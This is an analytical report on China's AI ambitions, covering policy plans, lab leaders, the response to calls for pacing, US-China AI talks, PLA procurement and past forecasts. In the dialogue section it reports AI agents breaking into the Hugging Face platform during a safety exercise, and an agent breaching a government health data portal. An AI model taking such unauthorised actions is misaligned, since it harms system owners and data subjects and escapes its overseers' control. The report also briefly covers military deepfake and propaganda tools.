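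The leadership uses national plans to show ministries and local governments what to prioritise. Local officials can then launch many kinds of projects in the name of those priorities. After the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, called for the development of AGI in spring 2023, Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong all announced AGI initiatives. ChinaTalk notes that the details dealt mostly with health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars. Counting only the announcements would give the misleading impression of a national AGI campaign.

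The Politburo's phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI or "general-purpose AI", which covers any system that handles many kinds of task. A couple of months after the meeting, an article in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI and described the general kind as still at an early stage. The Party usually follows big announcements with clarifications of this sort, so the article is good evidence that the leaders meant the more modest sense. They may still have meant AGI, because ChatGPT had come out a few months before the meeting and people were widely discussing human-level AI.

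English terms can mislead too. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", and the White House announced the September 2026 agreement with Beijing as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese government's text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, but China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The American name does not mean that Beijing agreed to talks specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense of machines far more capable than people.

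Chinese state newspapers print both government policy and commentary, and foreigners often confuse the two. In September 2026 Global Times carried the government's account of the first AI talks with Washington, given by a commerce ministry spokesman. The paper's editors also chose to print Tian Feng's own opinion, an attack on Anthropic's distillation claims. Readers of China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, need to make the same distinction.

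Officials also choose their words for foreign audiences. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, said in early 2025 that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". This could be a sincere description of policy or an attempt to avoid alarming Washington. Beijing gave up nothing by saying it, so the statement is weak evidence of China's actual policy.

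Budgets are more informative, but their headline totals often cover much more than AI. The Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, for example, includes robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials.

### The main plans

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Americans often cite this date, and OpenAI has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". But the planners set it five years before ChatGPT, when Beijing's priorities were facial recognition, surveillance, autonomous driving and industrial automation. A research "megaproject" from that period received only $300 million, which officials divided among dozens of small projects. The plan is evidence of a lasting wish to lead the world in AI, but it did not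 set a deadline for AGI.

The planners also wanted China to have a first set of AI laws, ethical standards and methods for assessing safety by 2025. In 2023, the Politburo called for developing AGI or general-purpose AI and, in the same sentence, for attention to preventing risks. In both cases the leadership treated safety as something to manage while developing AI.

The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025, calls for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets measure how widely people and companies use AI, so China could meet them with models a year behind the frontier, as long as the models were cheap and reliable. The risks listed in the document are also those of everyday use, such as false or discriminatory output and models whose workings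 nobody can explain.

Wei Wei, head of the science and technology department at China's industry ministry, said that more than 30 per cent of large manufacturers now use AI, according to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*. He also reported more than 400 models of humanoid robot and over 100 million smart devices sold since the government began a programme for AI in manufacturing at the end of 2025. He put the size of the AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($180 billion), well above the $100 billion that RAND gives as China's target. The two figures may not count the same businesses, and an official reporting on his own ministry's work has an incentive to use a broad definition.

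Wei also promised support for brain-inspired AI and for "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change. Some researchers regard both as possible routes to AGI. Beijing's plans evidently include ambitious research, although the ministry's figures are all about industry.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, covers the years to 2030. Chan (2026) told Congress that one of the plan's major priorities is "embodied AI", which means robots, self-driving vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. The planners also call for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on semiconductors. Chan compares the chip programme to the Manhattan Project. Americans who warn of a Chinese race to AGI often make the same comparison, but Chan is describing a national effort to make chips. More chips would be equally useful to a country that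 wanted AGI or a secure supply for its phones, factories and army.

### The dispute over AGI

In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a staged debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a "Skeptic". Under its demanding definition, someone who believes in AGI expects AI to surpass people in essentially all intellectual work, probably within years rather than decades, and thinks this justifies investment on a huge scale.

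People who believe China's AI development will not slow point to signals from its leaders and the ambition of its laboratories. Xi said in 2018 that AI would have a profound effect on economic development and international politics. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Within weeks of DeepSeek's success that winter, Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. On this view, China has no giant clusters of chips because of American export controls, and its companies would build them if they could.

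The sceptic replies that Beijing's actions don't match these words. The industry ministry included AGI in a round of research funding, but listed it alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The AGI projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, about 1 per cent of the 100,000 that American companies were putting into single clusters. At Xi's meeting with business leaders, the best seats went to hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. Liang's talk with Li Qiang was supposedly about the government's annual work report, which later promised wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers.

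The two sides disagree most sharply about why Chinese chips were so scattered. The sceptic cites estimates that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, and concludes that nobody with money believed in AGI strongly enough to bring them together. That argument is weaker now that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia comes close to the scale of one such cluster. But one large data centre does not show a plan to build AGI, since it can just as well serve ordinary customers.

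However, Beijing kept most of Nvidia's H200 chips out of China, which suggests that it does not believe AGI is very near. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought it would decide the contest with the United States, would have a strong reason to accept every good chip on offer. Beijing may have been preparing for a long race and feared relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Its decision is weaker evidence about whether it wants AGI eventually.

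ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case, particularly on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. It warned that its evidence came from early 2025, and that its assessment would change if the government or large investors began concentrating resources and speaking differently about AGI. One reader with experience of unofficial US-China talks on AI said in a comment that he had met more sceptics than believers there.

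Testimony to Congress in April 2026 supports the same reading. Chan said that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI and instead want a general-purpose technology that improves many industries. A Brookings commentary makes nearly the same argument, but Chan is a fellow there, so the two should not count as independent opinions. Both rely on published programmes and visible commercial activity, which cannot rule out a secret project. Both also acknowledge that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI.

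American officials and companies more often describe a race. Doug Burgum, the Secretary of the Interior, has warned of an "AI arms race", and others have called for an American Manhattan Project for AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Two countries can race without agreeing on the goal. Chinese companies competing to make the most capable models could also reach AGI even if their government had never set it as a goal.

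### Refusing to slow down without seeking AGI

Even if the sceptic is right about AGI, Beijing may still be unwilling to slow down. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of economic growth has good reasons not to. General models are the basis for the tools it wants in factories, hospitals and schools, and limiting those models might delay the benefits. The government might also suspect that a limit proposed by the leading country would preserve that country's lead.

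Disbelief in AGI could even make Chinese leaders firmer in refusing to slow down. Advocates of pacing mainly promise a lower risk of losing control of very powerful systems, and officials who think such systems are far off would see little value in that. Leaders who took AGI seriously might want to build it first, or might fear it enough to accept a treaty. ChinaTalk's believer cites Chinese thinkers' worries about human extinction as proof that they consider AGI possible, but those worries would also give them a reason to support limits.

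An agreement not to build models more capable than today's best American ones would leave Chinese laboratories several months of room to advance and would hardly affect the adoption targets of AI Plus. An agreement to cap each country's total computing power would do much more to hinder a government that wants to catch up. Evidence that Beijing does not seek AGI makes the first agreement more plausible but is little help in judging the second.

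### Company leaders

The heads of several Chinese laboratories say they want AGI. ChinaTalk collected most of the statements below in early 2025. The companies' conduct helps show how seriously to take these statements.

| Leader | On AGI | What the company has done |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | "Our destination is AGI" | Concentrated on efficient open-weight models, with no outside investors in early 2025 |
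| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | AGI is the "ultimate goal" | Committed $52.4 billion to cloud and AI hardware over three years |
| Tang Jie, Z.ai | Does research on superintelligence, with an "aim to lead the world" | Released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 between June and August 2026 |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | AGI is the only meaningful work for the next ten years | Raised $1 billion from Alibaba and released Kimi K3, its largest open model |
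| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | The road to AGI resembles the Long March | Built models that need relatively little compute |
| Robin Li, Baidu | Today's best AI is "far from AGI" | Expanded its Apollo Go robotaxi service abroad |

Wu gave the most commercial reason for wanting AGI. He defined it as AI that can do more than 80 per cent of what people can do, and argued that it would create the largest industry on Earth because wages make up half of the world's economic output. This is a case for investing in Alibaba as much as a research aim, but the company did plan to spend more in three years than its total capital expenditure in the ten years from 2015 to 2024.

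Alibaba's plan averages about $17.5 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, over four times as much. Alibaba will also rent the same data centres to ordinary businesses, so the spending would make sense even if Wu had no interest in AGI. His warning in late 2026 that the shortage of computing power could get worse is more informative than his ambitions, because investors do not like to hear it.

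Liang has less need to impress investors than a founder who is raising money, which makes his talk of AGI more credible. In early 2025, DeepSeek's only funding came from High-Flyer, the investment firm that owns it, and Liang complained that venture capitalists wanted quick returns and hesitated to back real innovation. DeepSeek's work on efficiency is equally consistent with pursuing AGI despite a lack of chips and with simply wanting cheaper models.

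The start-ups had far less money than their American rivals. Moonshot had received $1 billion from Alibaba, and Z.ai $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, while Microsoft had put about $14 billion into OpenAI. Some investors were changing their minds about AGI. Allen Zhu, a well-known Chinese venture capitalist who had called believers in AGI "delusional", said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it.

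Other experienced figures were less hopeful. Li said that nobody yet knew how to reach AGI, and 01.AI, former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, had backed away from building its own large foundation models. On catching up with the Americans, Tang was confident in his prediction about Anthropic's Fable model. Liang's warning against imitation was a call to his own industry to do better and is hard to read as a forecast either way.

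These statements and releases are good evidence that the leading laboratories will not slow down by choice while their competitors advance, but they don't show what would happen if Beijing ordered a slowdown. Company leaders know that they can lose official favour. A Chinese premier praised Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2013, and the government later targeted the company in its crackdown on technology firms.

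### Beijing's answer to the calls for pacing

The Chinese government first responded to Amodei's proposal through its foreign ministry, which warned against "fearmongering". Beijing had no official offer to accept or refuse, because the US government had not offered to slow down. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

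The ministry sounded more open after the two presidents met. On 28 September its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking with the United States about AI at the government level, according to the news agency Xinhua (2026). He also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. On 16 November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, answered a question about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The business news outlet Yicai (2026) quotes her as saying that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups.

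Across its answers, the ministry rejects alarm about AI and rules written by American-led groups. It does not make clear whether Beijing would accept a limit that bound both China and the United States. Beijing could more easily give public support to a proposal made through the United Nations, but that proposal would take longer to negotiate and might not slow AI development.

On 30 November, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published new essays calling for caution. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes how several senior Chinese experts replied at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that development comes first and that China should not hold its industry back unnecessarily. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy, said that scientific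 evidence and the market should decide the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with their own interests.

But both men accepted some limits. Gao wanted restrictions on systems that could go beyond what they were designed to do or change their own goals. Gong wanted safety standards and compulsory incident reporting, modeled on civil aviation. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who chaired the discussion, said that AI had already begun to help improve itself, which is what many American advocates of pacing fear most. But he too preferred other safeguards to a slowdown.

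Gao's proposal would restrain AI development if regulators enforced it, because it would stop companies from building or using certain systems. He and Amodei disagree about whether to slow the whole field, but much less about whether some systems are too dangerous to leave unrestricted. None of the three speakers can make commitments for the Chinese government, but they advise it, and their answers show which limits a Chinese official could defend in China.

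### Domestic rules and the risk framework

Beijing has delayed Chinese AI companies before. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until months later, after the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, had finished its rules for generative AI and granted a licence. ChinaTalk's sceptic takes this as proof that Beijing will hold back the use of AI to preserve control and social stability. Licensing still took several months for some companies in early 2025.

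These rules are a poor guide to how Beijing would treat a slowdown in research. They apply to services for the Chinese public and exempt companies that develop models without offering them to that public. A laboratory can therefore train the largest model it can afford and needs permission only before it launches a chatbot to the public. The regulator's first concern was the political content of chatbots' answers. Even so, because of the rules, Beijing has officials with the power to hold back a product and experience of doing so, which Washington has lacked.

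The government's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to addressing the worries behind the American proposals. A standards committee under the internet regulator first published it in 2024 and updated it in September 2025. It covers misuse, such as help with building weapons, and the risk that people lose control of AI. But the framework is guidance, so a company would not break the law by ignoring its advice on loss of control. ChinaTalk's believer is right that this kind of caution is compatible with wanting to build AGI.

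### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue of 2026 in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks. The spokesman for China's commerce ministry confirmed this on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). According to the Taiwanese news site UDN (2026), Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides and agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents. A drawback of discussing AI safety at trade talks is that officials who mainly negotiate tariffs can easily treat it as a bargaining chip.

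Experts told VOA they expected the incident channel to deal with accidents. In July about 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the Hugging Face platform during a safety exercise, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought such unauthorised access would be a likely reason for one government to notify the other. Chan gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings added deliberate attacks with AI, and said both leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems.

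Triolo said the two governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. They would also need technical staff to run the channel. China would have the domestic reporting it needs if it adopted Gong's idea of making reporting compulsory. The channel would not slow development by itself, since its purpose is to share information about past incidents. But it could give each side some experience in judging whether the other reports honestly, which any later agreement on pace would require.

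Expectations for the next round were low. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University hoped only for a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

The White House had promised an exchange "by November" and Beijing one "in November". UDN later reported that they had settled on 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would be closer to restraint than an incident channel is. No result of the November round was widely known by early December, so there is no evidence that the officials took up his suggestion.

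### What the Shenzhen summit produced

The clearest result of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was the understanding Bessent announced on human involvement in military decisions. VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. Xi said the countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to an account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

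Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no particular limit on military systems. Bessent did not explain whether human involvement would mean, for example, that a commander approves a whole operation once or confirms every attack. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 on a narrower principle, that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more operations, but without a shared text it is hard to tell what China has promised.

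The summit was part of a meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include both countries. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports that Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the officials' talks, said they had reached an "important consensus" on AI after discussing its safe deployment and responsible use. Washington had tightened its rules on remote access to chips the day before. UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* reports that after the forum, China also agreed to hold regular talks with Australia, an American ally, on AI safety, governance and applications. Beijing is willing to discuss safety with governments on the other side of the technology dispute, at least where the discussion does not commit it to slower development.

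On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new position for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China to lead. Trump did not say what the guardrails would cover, when the two governments would negotiate them or how each would check the other's compliance. If they included limits on training or releasing the most powerful models, Beijing would have to respond for the first time to a proposal from the American government for mutual limits. If they dealt only with accidents or weapons, Beijing's position on the pace of AI would remain uncertain.

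## Secrecy, military work and the record of earlier assessments

Officials and companies choose which speeches, plans and models to make public. Outsiders cannot test a model that a laboratory keeps to itself, read the budget of a classified project, or count the chips smuggled into China. They also know little about how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use commercial laboratories' models. These gaps make it possible to argue that China is secretly further ahead than the tests suggest, but they are just as compatible with the opposite view, since a secret programme can fail without outsiders hearing of it.

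China's supply of chips is highly uncertain. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank, judges that smuggling has probably been extensive enough to significantly undermine the American controls. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates for smuggled chips differ by about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The ways firms obtain chips also change. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of the Chinese press, includes a June report that large technology firms were increasingly buying Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips directly instead of through intermediaries.

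Military use of commercial models can leave even fewer traces. An army unit can download an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Alibaba and run it on its own computers without signing a contract or telling the company.

### What the army asks for and buys

The PLA advertises some of its purchases openly, partly to reach companies that have never worked for it. A request for proposal describes what a unit wants, and an award notice names the winner of the contract. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected thousands of both.

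For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. They selected the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked a sample of the model's work by hand. The notices named 1,560 winners, of which 338 had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. However, 11 of the 15 most successful bidders were traditional suppliers, either state-owned firms or research institutions with ties to the defence sector.

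The sums were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The total is roughly a twelfth of Epoch's estimate of what Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has cost so far. Growth was moderate. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so McFaul and colleagues compared May to December of each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, which is 20 per cent (the study gives 16), and their value rose by 12.5 per cent. A crash programme would probably have produced a bigger jump, unless the army paid for it through classified contracts.

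The paper does not claim its sample is representative, and the sample contains no classified documents. Its definition of "AI-related" is broad enough to include virtual-reality platforms and logistics systems.

A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), drew on more than 9,000 requests from the same two years to examine what the army wanted. Units wanted help finding ships and submarines, countering satellites, sorting intelligence, and making and detecting deepfakes. One asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a language model that would monitor the internet for early signs of an epidemic. Many requests were for software to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA may value particularly because it does not fully trust its officers' judgment.

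Most of these requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests trials rather than large deployments. None was for a major weapons system. The study cannot show whether any bidder delivered something that worked. The requests have since gone offline, so other researchers cannot easily check the quotations.

### Commercial models and American chips in military hands

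In April 2026, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, two of the CSET researchers, described newer requests from PLA units for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths. Other units asked for DeepSeek models for cyber training, propaganda and controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents, over about six months of 2025, for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

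These requests are better evidence of the army's interest than of its technical level. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba model with 32 billion. Both are far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says OpenAI needed about 25,000 processors to train GPT-4. A laboratory with 16 chips can adapt and use other people's models, but it can't build a frontier model of its own.

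McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's commercial laboratories would also slow its army. This follows for future capabilities if the army keeps relying on commercial models. It is less convincing for the uses in these documents, because the army already has access to the models it asked for and later export controls cannot remove that access.

Sources disagree about how many American chips China's army has. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the data vendor WireScreen, says the army has openly bought advanced Nvidia chips for years. It analyzes more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which name a specific chip. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest the army relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and that China had millions of domestic chips to spare.

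Both companies have commercial reasons for what they say, and neither claim fits the evidence well. A procurement record does not prove that the goods were delivered. The Wire China describes a supplier that won a contract worth about $117,000 in 2022, but the records do not show whether it ever supplied the goods. Nvidia's claim of "millions to spare", however, is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that Huawei will ship 1.5 million chips in 2026, or with the shortages at Tencent and Alibaba. The army could still get chips before other buyers, and the small systems in the published requests would not need many.

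### Military research papers

Chinese military researchers also publish in academic journals. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviewed dozens of Chinese papers on distillation from 2024 to 2026 and found authors from military universities, defence companies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

One group, from a unit that may belong to the PLA's Rocket Force, used answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train small models to summarise computer code. The group reported no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the summaries produced by the two models it compared. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counter-terrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, collected eight answers to each question from an OpenAI model, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and used the results to improve their own model. Engineers at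 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group shrank a security model until it could run on the processors inside street cameras.

Each experiment was meant to produce a small, cheap model for a narrow job. Cheung warns that because Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, the experiments used American models from 2023 and 2024 and show only the minimum of what the army can do now. This is a fair warning, but the papers don't show how far the army has advanced since. Cheung was looking for work on distillation, so the review also can't show how common such work is in Chinese military research as a whole. Published experiments also may never lead to systems that soldiers use.

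### US intelligence and Pentagon reports

American intelligence agencies have sources that university researchers lack, but they publish little about Chinese AI. In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and says that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. It credits China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. The assessment uses the phrase "no signs of slowing" to describe worldwide interest in AI, not China's progress.

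The U.S. Intelligence Community does not quantify the lag or say how confident it is in its judgments on Chinese AI, although it uses words such as "almost certainly" and "probably" elsewhere in the document. The 2025 edition was more explicit, saying that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That judgment was about an aim the Chinese government had announced in 2017. The 2025 edition also judged that the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people. The requests that CSET found for deepfakes and propaganda tools support that judgment.

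The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, found that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the performance gap with the leading American models during 2024 (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025). Epoch's index also shows the lag falling, from 14 months in May 2024 to between one and four months in January 2025. But the lag had grown again to about eight months by the time the report came out, so the Pentagon's finding no longer described the current trend.

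These documents are the unclassified versions of what the agencies know. If they do not mention a secret Chinese programme, there may be none, the agencies may not have found it, or they may not want to reveal how they found it.

### Whether China could hide a national AGI project

A secret state project to build AGI would need chips, electricity and researchers. How easily outsiders could detect it depends mainly on its size.

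*Why America Wins*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an idea of what a serious attempt would involve. In it, China starts to concentrate its computing power in 2026 and puts two-thirds of it into one national effort. Two-thirds of the chips that ChinaTalk counts inside China would be about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, or 15 times the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

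Chips in a secret project cannot also train Moonshot's models or serve Alibaba's customers, so a project of this size would leave Chinese companies with about 600,000 H100 equivalents at home, plus whatever they could rent abroad. Yet these companies released one strong model after another in 2026. Export controls and Beijing's own import limits explain the chip shortages at Tencent and Alibaba just as well as the state taking their chips would. A government that needed chips for a secret project would also be unlikely to have left 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

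Electricity use would be another sign. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1.2 million of them would need 840 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor, before counting cooling and other equipment. China generates so much power that this demand would not stand out in national statistics, but it might be detectable from satellite images like those Epoch used to study Huawei's site. Such images show buildings and cooling equipment but not who is using the computers inside, so a smaller project could occupy part of a known commercial data centre without changing its appearance.

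The researchers would be harder to replace than the buildings. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) counted Chinese institutions' papers at the NeurIPS conference from 2021 to 2024. Tsinghua University had 643, Huawei 228 and Tencent's AI laboratory 197, while an academy of a state-owned missile and space company had 9. Secret work does not appear at conferences, so the last figure may understate what the defence industry can do. But a national project would almost certainly have to recruit from the leading universities and companies, and colleagues abroad would notice if many well-known researchers stopped publishing or changed jobs at once. The AI passage of the 2026 US intelligence assessment discusses neither electricity use nor the movement of staff.

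Open sources do show that the government supports many developers at once. The 2026 American Affairs essay *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues that Beijing has not settled on any single approach to AI. Provinces and cities compete for AI companies, and Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million in a single computing voucher. But the central government coordinates some of the infrastructure through a network of eight national computing hubs, which lets a start-up in Shanghai train its models in Inner Mongolia. The government could use the same network to pool computing power for a state project. According to the essay, there are also new reasons to think that Party officials are taking superintelligence seriously.

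The state has also reportedly invested in DeepSeek. ETO summarises a Chinese report from mid-2026 that the company raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), of which 30 billion came from large institutional investors, including the government. Liang Wenfeng kept full voting control. If Beijing wanted a national champion in AGI, investing openly in a successful company would be easier than building a secret laboratory.

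McFaul and Bresnick, who have read thousands of army documents, write that to their knowledge commercial laboratories, not the government, are developing China's most capable models. ChinaTalk found no central AGI project in early 2025. Both assessments relied on open sources, which could easily miss a project with tens of thousands of chips. But a project that small would have less computing power than the leading American laboratories, and nothing suggests that secrecy would make it more efficient. A secret project large enough to overtake them would be much harder to hide, and the evidence on chips counts against the existence of one.

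### The surprise at DeepSeek R1

After the United States introduced its chip controls in October 2022, many Americans expected China to stay well behind. According to American Affairs, too many observers thought that Chinese companies could not make their own breakthroughs, either because they lacked advanced chips or could only copy. The 14-month lag of May 2024 gave this view some support, but it was wrong to expect the lag to stay that long.

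DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The following week, Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, which Recorded Future describes as the largest such loss in US history. Headline writers called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that surprised Americans in 1957.

Part of the shock came from early reports that DeepSeek's model had cost only $6 million. AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put the true cost nearer $1.6 billion. The two figures probably measure different things, since a single training run costs far less than all the chips a company owns. But DeepSeek could not have done its work with only $6 million, and it had bought many of its chips before the controls tightened. AI Futures Project also thought that Western models of the same period probably performed better for their price.

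Many commentators thus went from underestimating Chinese laboratories to overestimating them within a few weeks. If investors sold Nvidia's shares because they thought efficient models would need fewer chips, they were wrong too. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026.

### How the forecasts turned out

Some expectations from before and during 2025 are specific enough to compare with later events.

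| Expectation | What happened | View of China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Common American belief before 2025: Chinese laboratories can't make breakthroughs of their own | R1 matched American models that were one to four months old | Too low |
| IDC: 1,037 EFLOPS of AI computing in China by December 2025 | Officials reported 1,590 | Too low, unless officials changed what they count |
| Recorded Future, May 2025: a lag of three to six months that is getting shorter | About eight months in December 2025 and five in July 2026 | Size about right, trend too high |
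| AI Futures Project, 2025: China has 15 per cent of AI chips through 2027 and the US 75 per cent | 10 and 72 per cent in October 2026, by location | Slightly too high |
| AI Futures Project, 2025: Chinese-made chips will not matter much by 2027 | Huawei's expected output in 2026 is about 4 per cent of Nvidia's | About right so far |
| AI Futures Project, 2025: China starts to concentrate its compute in 2026 | Companies and provinces were still competing | Too high so far |

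Recorded Future based its estimate of China's lag on benchmarks, expert opinion and Elo scores, which rank models by how often people prefer their answers. These votes are a poor measure of performance on long or difficult tasks, where Chinese models tend to be weaker. The company was right that Chinese models might sometimes outperform American ones in particular fields, as Kimi K3 did in web design. Its main forecast, that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States by 2030, cannot yet be judged.

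The same study shows why stated confidence needs checking. Recorded Future measured how far Chinese models lagged and said the gap was "likely" three to six months. It used the stronger phrase "almost certainly" for its claim that China regards leadership in the race to AGI as critical to national security, a claim that specialists on Chinese policy dispute.

AI Futures Project's figure for China's share of chips looks more accurate if chips rented abroad are included, as in ChinaTalk's count. The group deliberately assumed in China's favour that Chinese computing power would be concentrated, to show that the United States would keep its lead even then. It would be unfair to count that assumption as an ordinary failed prediction.

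The missing concentration does matter, however, for the group's explanation of the lag. The group expected China to stay three to six months behind through 2028, and said that a country with a fifth of America's computing power could stay that close only by concentrating it. China has not concentrated its computing power, yet its lag on Epoch's index has since been only about two months longer than the group expected. Chinese laboratories evidently gained more from efficient methods and fast following than the group allowed for in its argument about computing power.

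The group also forecast that successes like R1 would be harder to achieve under the chip controls, and this has held up fairly well. Of the later Chinese record-holders on Epoch's index, only Alibaba's July 2025 model came within four months of the American frontier.

Before 2025 the common mistake was to underestimate Chinese laboratories, and after R1 it was more often to overestimate how fast they would catch up. In both periods, people assumed the latest trend would continue. These are only a few cases, and the well-known ones are not a fair sample, because a Chinese success that nobody predicted makes headlines and a predicted one that never happens does not.

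Chinese specialists also worry about a rival's strength. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 articles by Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics from 2020 to 2022. Many of these writers feared that the PLA was behind the American military in developing and using AI. Specialists in either country may exaggerate such a gap because doing so helps them win funding.

### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

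During the Cold War, Americans made both kinds of error within a few years. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 surprised an American public that had underestimated Soviet rocketry. Americans then came to fear a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles. American leaders had poor information about the Soviet arsenal until 1961, when photographs from the new Corona satellites gave them reliable evidence that the lead did not exist.

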